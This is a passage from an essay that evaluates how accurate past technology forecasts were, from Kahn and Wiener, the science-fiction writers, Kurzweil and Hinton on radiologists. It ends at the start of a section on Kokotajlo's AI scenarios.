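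That rule is fairly strict. If seven experts chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and a variety of uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and a cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. The experts agreed most about plainly worded forecasts and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

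Being right 45% of the time would be respectable for someone who had claimed about 45% confidence, but Kahn and Wiener claimed far more. They wrote that some responsible expert thought each innovation very likely to succeed by 2000, and that they probably agreed in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to come true. Their next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports his reading. They described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought everything on the first list was more likely than that.

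If they gave each forecast 92.5% and 45% came true, their Brier score was about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Even if "very likely" meant only 65% to them, they would have scored 0.29, so they were overconfident on any plausible reading. Muehlhauser admits that it is harder to say whether 45% was a good hit rate, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were.

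### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, argued in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that long-range predictions have a better record than people think. He had a stake in the answer because he believed that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics often replied that nobody can foresee such things. He therefore commissioned a small research group, Arb Research, to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. All three thought hard about future technology but were famous for their entertaining stories, so he hoped that choosing them would avoid selecting people who were famous for having been right.

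He may not have avoided selection bias completely. In a comment on the essay, a reader suggested that writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly would have struggled to become classic authors. Arb ignored the fiction, which reduces the bias, but someone with good judgement about the future probably uses it in both stories and essays.

In about eight weeks, Arb gathered 475 files, roughly a third of everything the three men had written outside fiction. Its staff searched them for predictions and hired contractors to help mark each one as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Few of the predictions had clear dates, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The marks therefore mostly show whether something has happened by now, and little about timing. Karnofsky used only the predictions with horizons of at least thirty years.

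| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate leaving out the ambiguous | Hit rate counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky left out the ambiguous predictions and described Asimov and Clarke as getting about half right and Heinlein as "closer to 35%", although his table gives Heinlein 32%. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke thought in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

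Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Of the predictions rated 4 or 5 that had a clear outcome, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Heinlein's correct predictions were mostly that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) gave Arb's verdict that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

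Karnofsky argued that if the three writers' casual guesses came true nearly half the time, today's more careful forecasts of advanced AI deserve to be taken seriously. Today's forecasters, he said, survey hundreds of researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports and train themselves in calibration. One commenter expected the more careful forecasts to do worse, because people who write reports for institutions care about looking respectable as well as being right. Kahn and Wiener's list is a small test of this. A think tank worked on their book for five years, and the list did about as well as Asimov's essays and interviews. The two sets of predictions may not have been equally hard, but the comparison gives no sign that the extra work helped.

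### The case that the record is poor

Later in 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing the people himself, and checked those whose predictions were old and clear enough to judge. None had a good record. He then added a few people outside futurism whom he remembered as having predicted well.

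| Person | Luu's score | Luu's account of how they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Treated quantum physics, computers and biotechnology as answers to everything |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Assumed exponential growth almost everywhere |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | Extended existing trends |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Knew his own industry in depth |
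| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Took the safe side of other people's rash bets |

Luu gave several famous futurists no accuracy percentage. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, was mostly too vague to score, though Luu found that he tended to predict that a trend would continue just as it was about to stop. Buckminster Fuller made too few clear predictions to rate, and Luu found none that was right.

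Luu scored predictions as written. Every part had to be true, near misses counted as wrong, and a statement that something "may" happen did not count as a prediction, since no outcome could refute it. He blamed the low scores on futurists applying one or two big ideas to every subject, knowing those subjects only superficially, ignoring the drawbacks of new technology and never studying their own mistakes. The better predictors knew their fields in detail and judged their own predictions strictly. Yegge, for example, thought the reasonably good score Luu gave him was too generous.

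This advice is sensible, but Luu's comparison is weak evidence for it. He chose the successful predictors from memory and acknowledged that this invites a selection effect. Yegge's predictions mostly covered the next five to ten years, while most of the futurists looked further ahead. Caplan won all 23 of the bets he had reported, but largely by betting that nothing dramatic would happen. Someone who bets this way will usually be right but won't foresee a transformation until it is nearly certain. Luu also praised Microsoft's leaders for their 1990s memos on the future of the internet, but the memos contain no dates and he couldn't score them.

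Luu also doubted Karnofsky's conclusion about AI. Karnofsky had relied partly on a model that put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 anywhere from 34% to 88%, depending on how fast computing became cheaper. Luu thought there was little basis for that input. In his view, probabilities and long reports help only if the forecaster understands what drives the answer. AI's rapid progress since 2022 has made Karnofsky's view of the century look much less eccentric, but it doesn't show that the record of old futurists was a good argument for that view.

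### Predictions that the scorers marked differently

Some of the disagreement is about what a prediction meant. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that "all aircraft will be controlled by a giant radar net" run by an electronic brain across a whole continent. Arb marked this right, apparently because of autopilots and an American airborne command post. A reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's essay that Heinlein meant a central computer would fly the planes. Arb's data collector agreed and said he would change the mark to "ambiguous", but the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss.

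The same reader challenged another mark in the opposite direction. Heinlein had also written, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb read "space travel" as travel for ordinary people and marked the prediction wrong, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after Heinlein wrote this. The sentence comes from a passage about an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon and wants her relatives to visit. After finding his own copy of the book, the reader accepted that the context suggested Arb's reading.

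Luu and Arb also disagreed about whether some passages were predictions. In one passage, the writer asks whether the public would lose interest in sport if computers made the results more predictable, or whether enough uncertainty would remain. Arb marked it as clearly right, but Luu refused to mark it because a writer who only asks questions can't be wrong.

Two people can agree on the facts and still score Kurzweil's predictions differently. He predicted that by 2009 computer displays would project images directly onto people's eyes, and he counts this as correct because such displays existed and he never said they would be common. Luu marks a similar prediction, about displays built into eyeglasses, as wrong because pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999. If a few specialised devices are enough to make the prediction correct, it was already true when Kurzweil made it.

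Scorers who use similar rules don't always agree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a language model a newspaper article by Asimov and roughly the same scoring system that Arb had used. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. Because the model was generally harsher than Arb, Spicer had already adjusted its instructions to bring the scores closer. A scorer with no knowledge of Arb's results might therefore have agreed less often.

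### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil's predictions have been scored more thoroughly than any other futurist's. He developed the first scanner that could read text in any typeface, and built a reading machine for blind people around it. He also proposed a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that measures of information technology, such as the computing power a dollar buys, grow exponentially and predictably, even through wars and recessions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he used this law to predict what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

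Kurzweil reviewed that book's 147 predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning only a few years away, for a total of 86%. He rated 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe his scores as the results of commissioned investigations, but Kurzweil presents this one as his own review. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he repeated the 86% figure and attributed it to "a 150-page paper" available online, without mentioning in that answer that he had written it. When asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

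Other reviewers of the 2009 predictions were less impressed. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of them wrong. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil tended to pair accurate statements with doubtful ones. For example, Kurzweil correctly predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes by 2009, but added in the same sentence that people would commonly wear them in rings and earrings. Rennie also pointed out that Kurzweil's most celebrated prediction, a public internet, was less original than it seemed. In 1987, three years before Kurzweil published it, French households were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

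Stuart Armstrong wanted people other than Kurzweil and his critics to grade the predictions. He first judged ten of them himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then split the book's claims about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each received the statements in random order. He asked them to mark a statement true if it held by 2011, and to consider whether it would have helped someone in 1999 who was planning ahead. He also told them not to penalize triviality, so "Computers will get faster" would count as a true prediction.

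The volunteers made 531 judgements. Armstrong and colleagues report that 27% of these were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false", 32% "false" and 11% "cannot decide". *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) also reports results from a separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia, who found only 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The Youtopia volunteers did not work in random order, so their judgements deserve somewhat less weight.

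In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. About 24% of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true". Karnofsky notes that 52% were flatly "false", and he calls Kurzweil's overall record something between "mediocre" and "fine". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional phone calls, and they marked all five false. They rated "the human underclass continues as an issue" as the truest statement. The second truest was Kurzweil's prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did, which Armstrong thought was far from obvious in 1999.

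| Who marked | Predictions for | Number of predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |
| Luu | Various years up to 2019 | 59 | 7% |

### Why the scores differ

These percentages cover different predictions, though people often quote them as if they were comparable. Kurzweil's 86% covers only his predictions for 2009. Luu used a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86%, and more than half of its entries were for 2019. Armstrong's two exercises suggest that the longer horizon matters a lot, since the share of favorable judgements fell from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty.

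Kurzweil's score for his 2009 predictions differs from that of Armstrong's volunteers mostly because they interpreted the predictions differently. Lateness explains little of the gap, since only 8 points of Kurzweil's 86% come from predictions he admits were late, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years. Kurzweil called 78% of his predictions entirely correct, while only 27% of the volunteers' judgements were an unqualified "true". He insists, for example, that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" in 2009, pointing to certain image sensors and other specialised parts. Rennie answered that they were a niche product, citing a market survey that expected them to make up only about 6% of the non-memory chip market even by 2015.

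Kurzweil fairly complains that some of his critics listed a few failures and ignored his other predictions. The volunteers may also not have known about some of the devices he had in mind. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested a good test, showing volunteers his defence of each prediction and seeing how many changed their marks. But people in 1999 couldn't have read those defences. Anyone who planned a business around his prediction that a device would be "common" would have lost money if he meant only that it would be "on sale somewhere".

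The number of predictions in a book also depends on who is counting. Kurzweil first counted 108 of his predictions for 2009, then 147, and Armstrong counted 172. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can raise its author's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Under Luu's rule that every part must be right, the pair would have scored nothing. Luu applied that rule to a prediction of personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and marked it wrong because only the book-sized ones had come true.

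Counting several claims as one prediction can greatly lower a score. If each claim has a 42% chance of being right and the claims are independent, a prediction made of three claims will be entirely right only 7% of the time (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42). The match with Luu's figure is a coincidence, since he marked a different list and Kurzweil's claims are often right or wrong together. But two careful people could read the same book and arrive at 42% and 7% by grouping its claims differently.

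Luu also objected to how Armstrong added up the marks for 2019. About 12% of all the judgements were "true", but Luu pointed out that this doesn't mean 12% of the predictions were. He averaged the marks for each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". That standard is demanding, because a prediction that 80% of volunteers mark "true" (1 on Armstrong's scale) and 20% mark "weakly false" (4) averages 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu also worried that volunteers had skipped questions. This is a reasonable concern about the 2009 exercise, in which one volunteer made almost a third of the judgements, but less so about 2019, when 24 of the 34 marked everything and Armstrong got practically the same result after removing the four who had left gaps.

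The volunteers' 30% to 42% is the best guide to how much to trust a Kurzweil prediction ten years ahead, because the volunteers had no reputation to protect and most of them judged the statements in random order. Luu's 7% measures only how often a whole prediction comes true exactly as written. Kurzweil's own 86% deserves almost no weight, because he settled nearly every doubtful case in his own favor after he knew the outcome.

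None of these scores shows whether Kurzweil predicted better than his contemporaries. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was far better than chance, but when a reader asked how he had calculated chance, he replied that it was a subjective impression. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes tended to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, an existing treatment for deafness, or the absence of a global economic collapse, but Armstrong and colleagues thought many of the predictions were impressively specific. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading the 1999 book in high school and noting in the margin which predictions he agreed with. A few hundred copies annotated this way would allow a better comparison with his contemporaries than scoring the predictions in hindsight.

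Some predictions marked as failures also look better in 2026. Luu, writing shortly before ChatGPT was released, gave Kurzweil no credit for predicting that by 2019 computers would make their own art and music and people would talk to assistants with personalities of their choice. Both are now ordinary. Other predictions for 2019 remain wrong, including computers made of carbon nanotubes and virtual reality that convinces the sense of touch. A commenter who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* around 2020 thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware and biology. Armstrong has suggested marking the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039, which would show whether Kurzweil was about ten years early or expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does.

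### Kurzweil's date of 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast for AI has not reached its deadline. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2010 that he was confident that by 2029 researchers would reverse-engineer the human brain and build an AI that could pass as human. He had bet $20,000 on it against Mitchell Kapor, a computing pioneer. Neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do it.

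As of December 2026, Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 has three years left, and the date no longer looks eccentric. It falls within Hassabis's "few short years", although it is eleven years earlier than the median answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey. If human-level AI arrives by then, Kurzweil will deserve credit for choosing a date that most specialists considered too early and keeping to it.

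He would deserve less credit for the reasons he gave. Engineers have not reverse-engineered the brain, and they built today's leading AI systems mostly by training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. His computing trend mattered, because that training needs enormous computing power. But a judge who required every part of the prediction to come true, as Luu does, would probably mark it wrong even if human-level AI appeared next year. Scoring the date separately would be more useful to anyone who cares mainly about when such AI will arrive.

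Kurzweil hasn't treated all his dates this way. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. Unlike a fixed date, which can at least turn out to be right, a date that moves back by more than a year each year is very weak evidence.

### What the scorers agree on

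Apart from Kurzweil, the scorers agree that futurists are far too sure of themselves. Muehlhauser found this in Kahn and Wiener, and Armstrong and colleagues found it in how Kurzweil graded his own predictions. Karnofsky agrees, but he treats overconfidence as a separate issue from whether people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. A forecaster who claims 95% confidence and is right 45% of the time is still useful to a reader who knows to adjust for the overconfidence.

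Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Luu about extrapolating trends. They reject the law of accelerating returns as a theory of evolution and history, because slightly different luck with meteors or plagues could have shifted its dates enormously. But they consider it sturdy as a rule about computing, and they advise listeners to trust Kurzweil's model more than his judgement. Luu thinks the extrapolation was the mistake. He writes that around 2000 even undergraduates learned that smaller transistors would soon stop delivering the usual gains in speed, and that futurists who had asked any chip engineer would have been more cautious.

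Someone can get a trend right and still be wrong about how it will change people's lives. Dixon was roughly right in 1998 that phone lines would get much cheaper, and he concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's reading of many old predictions, describes this as the usual pattern. Futurists judged what would become technically possible much better than educated opinion of their time did, but they were often too optimistic about dates and were poor at foreseeing social consequences or which products would sell. A commenter gave the example of airships, which people foresaw long before anyone could build one, though almost all of them were wrong about what airships would be good for.

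Arb's scores support this, although Karnofsky didn't compare the groups directly. Excluding ambiguous cases, the three writers together were right on 110 of 216 predictions (51%) about what technology would be able to do and 61 of 173 (35%) about its effects on the economy and culture. Each writer did better on technology than on its effects. Asimov scored 73% and 32%, Clarke 51% and 40%, and Heinlein 41% and 19%.

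The evidence on dates is more mixed. Only 18 of the clearly marked predictions combined a definite date with a difficult claim about technology, and the writers got 11 of those right. That is better than their overall record, but Asimov and Clarke made 17 of the 18, and another 7 were too ambiguous to count. A sample this small can't outweigh the founders' missed deadlines or Kurzweil's results for 2019.

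## Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists, 2016

Like the science-fiction writers, Geoffrey Hinton was better at foreseeing technology than its effects on the economy. He did much of the early work on neural networks and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for it. One of his best-known forecasts was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He gave it two deadlines, the later one in 2026.

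### Three claims in one remark

Hinton made the forecast in 2016 at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. According to The New Republic, he went on to say it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, would do better than radiologists. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who is "already over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down".

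The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that two other eminent AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling. The agreement on stage was weak evidence, though, because all three researchers were experts in the same subject and none worked in a hospital.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also depends on a second claim, that hospitals will no longer need radiologists. Hinton didn't state this outright, but his comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff makes little sense without it.

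The first claim is also ambiguous. A commenter on the forum question *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took it to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, except where the law requires a doctor. But Hinton's words, "do better than radiologists", could mean only that AI would read scans more accurately.

### Whether AI reads scans better

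Hinton was right very quickly about single tasks. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. There are now many such single-task models. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that one model for detecting prostate cancer had an AUC of 89% on scans from outside its development data. AUC is the chance that a model will give a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 50%.

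The models perform less well in practice than these results suggest. They can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article. Most of them also answer only one question about one kind of scan, such as whether a chest CT shows a broken rib, while a radiologist has to notice anything wrong, including problems nobody thought to ask about.

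*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) tested this broader skill with 50 difficult cases. Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose AI models had to name the most specific diagnosis they could from each image. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Four years after Hinton's first deadline, general-purpose AI was still far behind experts on hard cases, though these scores don't measure how it would do on routine scans.

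The gap then narrowed quickly. In November 2025, Datta and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model had scored 51% on the same cases. A second version of the exam, in 2026, tested 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the best model was almost as accurate as the human experts. However, the main score also depends on confidence. A confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer gains, and "I don't know" scores zero. The best model scored 758 out of 2,000 on that measure, compared with 988.7 for the experts, because the models too often guessed when they should have left the case to a doctor.

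The best evidence for Hinton's prediction comes from a specialised model, DAMO RADAR, which the Chinese company Alibaba and its partners published in *Science* in September 2026. It checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) gives the results in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The model and 26 radiologists judged scans from 300 patients, and on average the model did better than all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones. However, the radiologists did not have the patients' symptoms, medical history and laboratory results, which they would have in normal practice.

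A radiologist also has to write a report that other doctors can rely on. *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, a page by the AI company Harrison.ai, describes a 2026 study in which radiologists from two American hospital systems judged AI reports on 212 chest X-rays. The best system was Harrison.ai's own, and the radiologists accepted its reports at most 75.5% of the time.

By 2021, Hinton's first claim had therefore proved right for many single findings but wrong for the full range of scans. His ten-year prediction was narrowly wrong. If "better than radiologists" means better than a typical radiologist, one could judge it correct for abdominal CT, but the human experts still scored higher on the second RadLE exam.

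### Whether hospitals still need radiologists

The second claim was plainly wrong. The figures below are for the United States, the source of most reporting on Hinton's forecast. The Mayo Clinic figures are from Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

| Measure | Latest figure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | No total given | Up about 10% in ten years | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
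| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025 | Up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Advertised jobs | 7,469 in May 2026 | 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,208 in 2025, a record | Up 4% in a year | Gans, quoting Mousa |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota | 400 in 2025 | Up 55% since 2016 | Stempniak |

Inflation accounts for much of the rise in pay. Mousa's slightly older figure of $520,000 was 48% higher than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period. Still, employers wouldn't raise radiologists' pay in real terms, or leave over a thousand radiologist jobs unfilled for months, if they no longer needed radiologists.

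AI may still have affected employment. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI. Radiologists also absorbed some of the extra work by reading more scans each, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a former radiologist who says his colleagues are burning out.

### Why the jobs survived

According to Mousa's figures, radiologists spend only 36% of their time reading scans. They spend the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and checking that doctors have ordered the right scan.

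In tests of DAMO RADAR, radiologists who had the model's help took 30.7% less time per case. Reading scans takes 36% of a radiologist's working time, so if AI saved that much on every kind of scan, it would free roughly 11% of the total (0.36 × 0.307). A hospital with 100 radiologists could then manage with about 89. But if it also had 25% more scans, and the other work grew in proportion, it would need about 111 (89 × 1.25). Even if AI did all the reading, the hospital would still need about 64 radiologists for the other work, and a 56% increase in scans would bring the number back to 100.

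Cheaper reading can itself increase caseloads, because doctors order more scans when results come back faster and cost less. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives this as one reason for the growth, along with an older population and wider health insurance. Nobody has measured how much of the growth is due to AI, and some of it would certainly have happened anyway.

The law also protects the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, even if an AI could read it perfectly. It is unclear who would be responsible if an AI working alone missed a tumour. Gans, citing Mousa's article, reports that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients at once, and that developers who retrain an approved model have to get it approved again.

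Some hospital managers think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." The opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes him and argues that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists in any meaningful way. Neither side is neutral, since Katz has a budget to balance and radiologists have jobs to protect. Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine a better argument for keeping both radiologists and AI. If AI finds 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists find 90%, the radiologists will still catch some of the 5% that the AI missed, because people and machines make different mistakes.

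Gans thinks the survival of radiology as a profession should make us more confident that AI won't displace people in other jobs, since radiology looked especially vulnerable. Some company leaders now use the same example to calm fears about job losses. But few occupations have a payment rule that requires a licensed human to do the final step, and many involve a narrower range of tasks. Radiology is good evidence that AI can automate a task without eliminating the job, but weak evidence about how jobs with less legal protection and less varied work would fare.

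### Hinton's own account

Lohr (2025) revisited the prediction nine years later in a *New York Times* article, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he now predicted that a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images, making radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

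This makes the first claim more defensible, because "do better than radiologists" can reasonably mean "read images better", and on that reading his ten-year date was close. But if AI was going to take over only the image analysis, someone still had to do the other two-thirds of the work, and Hinton had no grounds for telling medical schools to stop training radiologists.

His claim that he was right about the direction earns him less credit. Few people in 2016 would have been surprised that AI would get better at reading scans, so they would have learned little from a forecast of that alone. Radiologists working with AI is also a different outcome from the one his coyote comparison implied, in which AI replaces them. It is much closer to what Langlotz said in reply to Hinton almost a decade ago, that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't.

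Hinton has changed his dates as well. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he has also said he was wrong by about a factor of three, and tripling his original five years gives 2031. The 2023 forecast moved his deadline back by at least twelve years after only seven had passed, much as Kurzweil did with life expectancy. Hinton may have overcorrected, because if AI keeps improving as it did between the two RadLE exams, it could match radiologists at reading scans well before 2033.

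### Knowing the technology and knowing the work

When asked in the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* why he still had a job, John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, said the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Hinton knew as well as anyone how quickly neural networks were improving, and he judged fairly well what they would be able to do. But he had no special knowledge of how radiologists spend their day, who pays them or who gets sued when they make a mistake.

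Radiologists did know these things, and many of them rejected the forecast at the time. Matthew Callstrom, who chairs radiology at the Mayo Clinic, told Lohr that he and his colleagues hadn't expected AI to replace them because they knew how hard their work was. But people in most professions would say that about their own jobs whether or not it was true, so the denial alone couldn't have told a listener much in 2016. The department's actions were more informative. It set up a team to find AI tools that would improve its work, and the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 models while employing far more radiologists than before.

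Gans and his co-authors were neither radiologists nor AI researchers. For their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, they examined radiologists' work and listed five roles that would remain for people, at least in the short and medium term. People would choose which images to take, use live images during medical procedures, interpret the machine's output, train machines on new technologies, and overrule the machine when they had information it lacked. The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles. Gans admits to gloating about the passage, and he has some right to, since it was published long before anyone knew the outcome.

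A careful listener in 2016 could have given considerable weight to Hinton's claim about image reading but very little to his career advice. The advice also depended on how much of a radiologist's job was image reading, which the listener could have learned from a radiologist.

### The cost of following the advice

Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes ten or eleven years after college, including four years of medical school. Someone who started medical school in 2016 is only now beginning to practise, in a market with thousands of vacancies. If every American programme had stopped taking trainees in 2016, there would have been no new radiologists after about 2021. At roughly a thousand training places a year, the shortage would now be larger by at least five thousand.

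Training programmes ignored Hinton's advice, but it seems to have put some students off radiology. A radiology resident wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that he knew "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Some of his fellow residents believed Hinton and planned to take the best-paid job they could find and save money until the work ran out.

*Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports a survey of 101 medical students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had ever considered radiology, 11 had given up the idea because of AI. That is a large share of a very small group, and almost two-thirds of all the students surveyed said they didn't know much about the new AI technologies. *Changes in Radiology Due to Artificial Intelligence That Can Attract Medical Students* cites a 2022 study in which half of the students who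 had radiology among their top three choices worried about AI's effect on it, though this doesn't show that they gave up on radiology.

The evidence from France is less convincing. Radiology fell from the most attractive specialty for new French residents in 2012 to the seventh in 2017. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* links this fall to enthusiastic talk about AI, including a remark by Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants. But Hinton spoke in 2016, so he can't have caused a decline that had already begun.

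None of these surveys separates Hinton's influence from that of others who predicted the end of radiology. There is also no sign that he reduced the number of American radiologists, since training places reached a record in 2025 and radiology is still among the most competitive specialties. The students who gave up on radiology probably lost more than the hospitals did, because other applicants took their places.

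Training may also matter more as AI improves. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely hand a task to a machine unless they understand the task well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. They learn this partly by reading thousands of easy scans, which AI is likely to take over first. In a mammogram study described in Knowable Magazine, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate when the AI gave them a wrong answer.

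## Scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who have both worked at OpenAI, have described the coming years of AI at much greater length than Hinton's few sentences about radiologists. They have made dozens of claims about technology, business and politics, with dates attached. Enough of those dates have passed to give each of them a partial record, which few others with recent visions of AI have.

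### A story written one year at a time

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Starting from the AI of 2021, he wrote his best guess about 2022. He then treated that guess as fact, asked what would plausibly follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026. The scenario gives few probabilities, and he didn't expect all of it to come true.

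In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about how his predictions had turned out. He told her that he had mostly looked for the obvious next step once each technology existed. The language models of 2021 predicted text, so he reasoned that companies would train them to write useful text, which would lead to chatbots. Chatbots could then search the web and write "notes to self" while working through a problem. After that, several copies of a model could divide up a task and check one another's work, which he called a "bureaucracy". Engineers now call the notes chain of thought and the bureaucracies agent frameworks. He predicted the size and cost of models by extending recent trends. He says he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

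### The marks for 2022 to 2024

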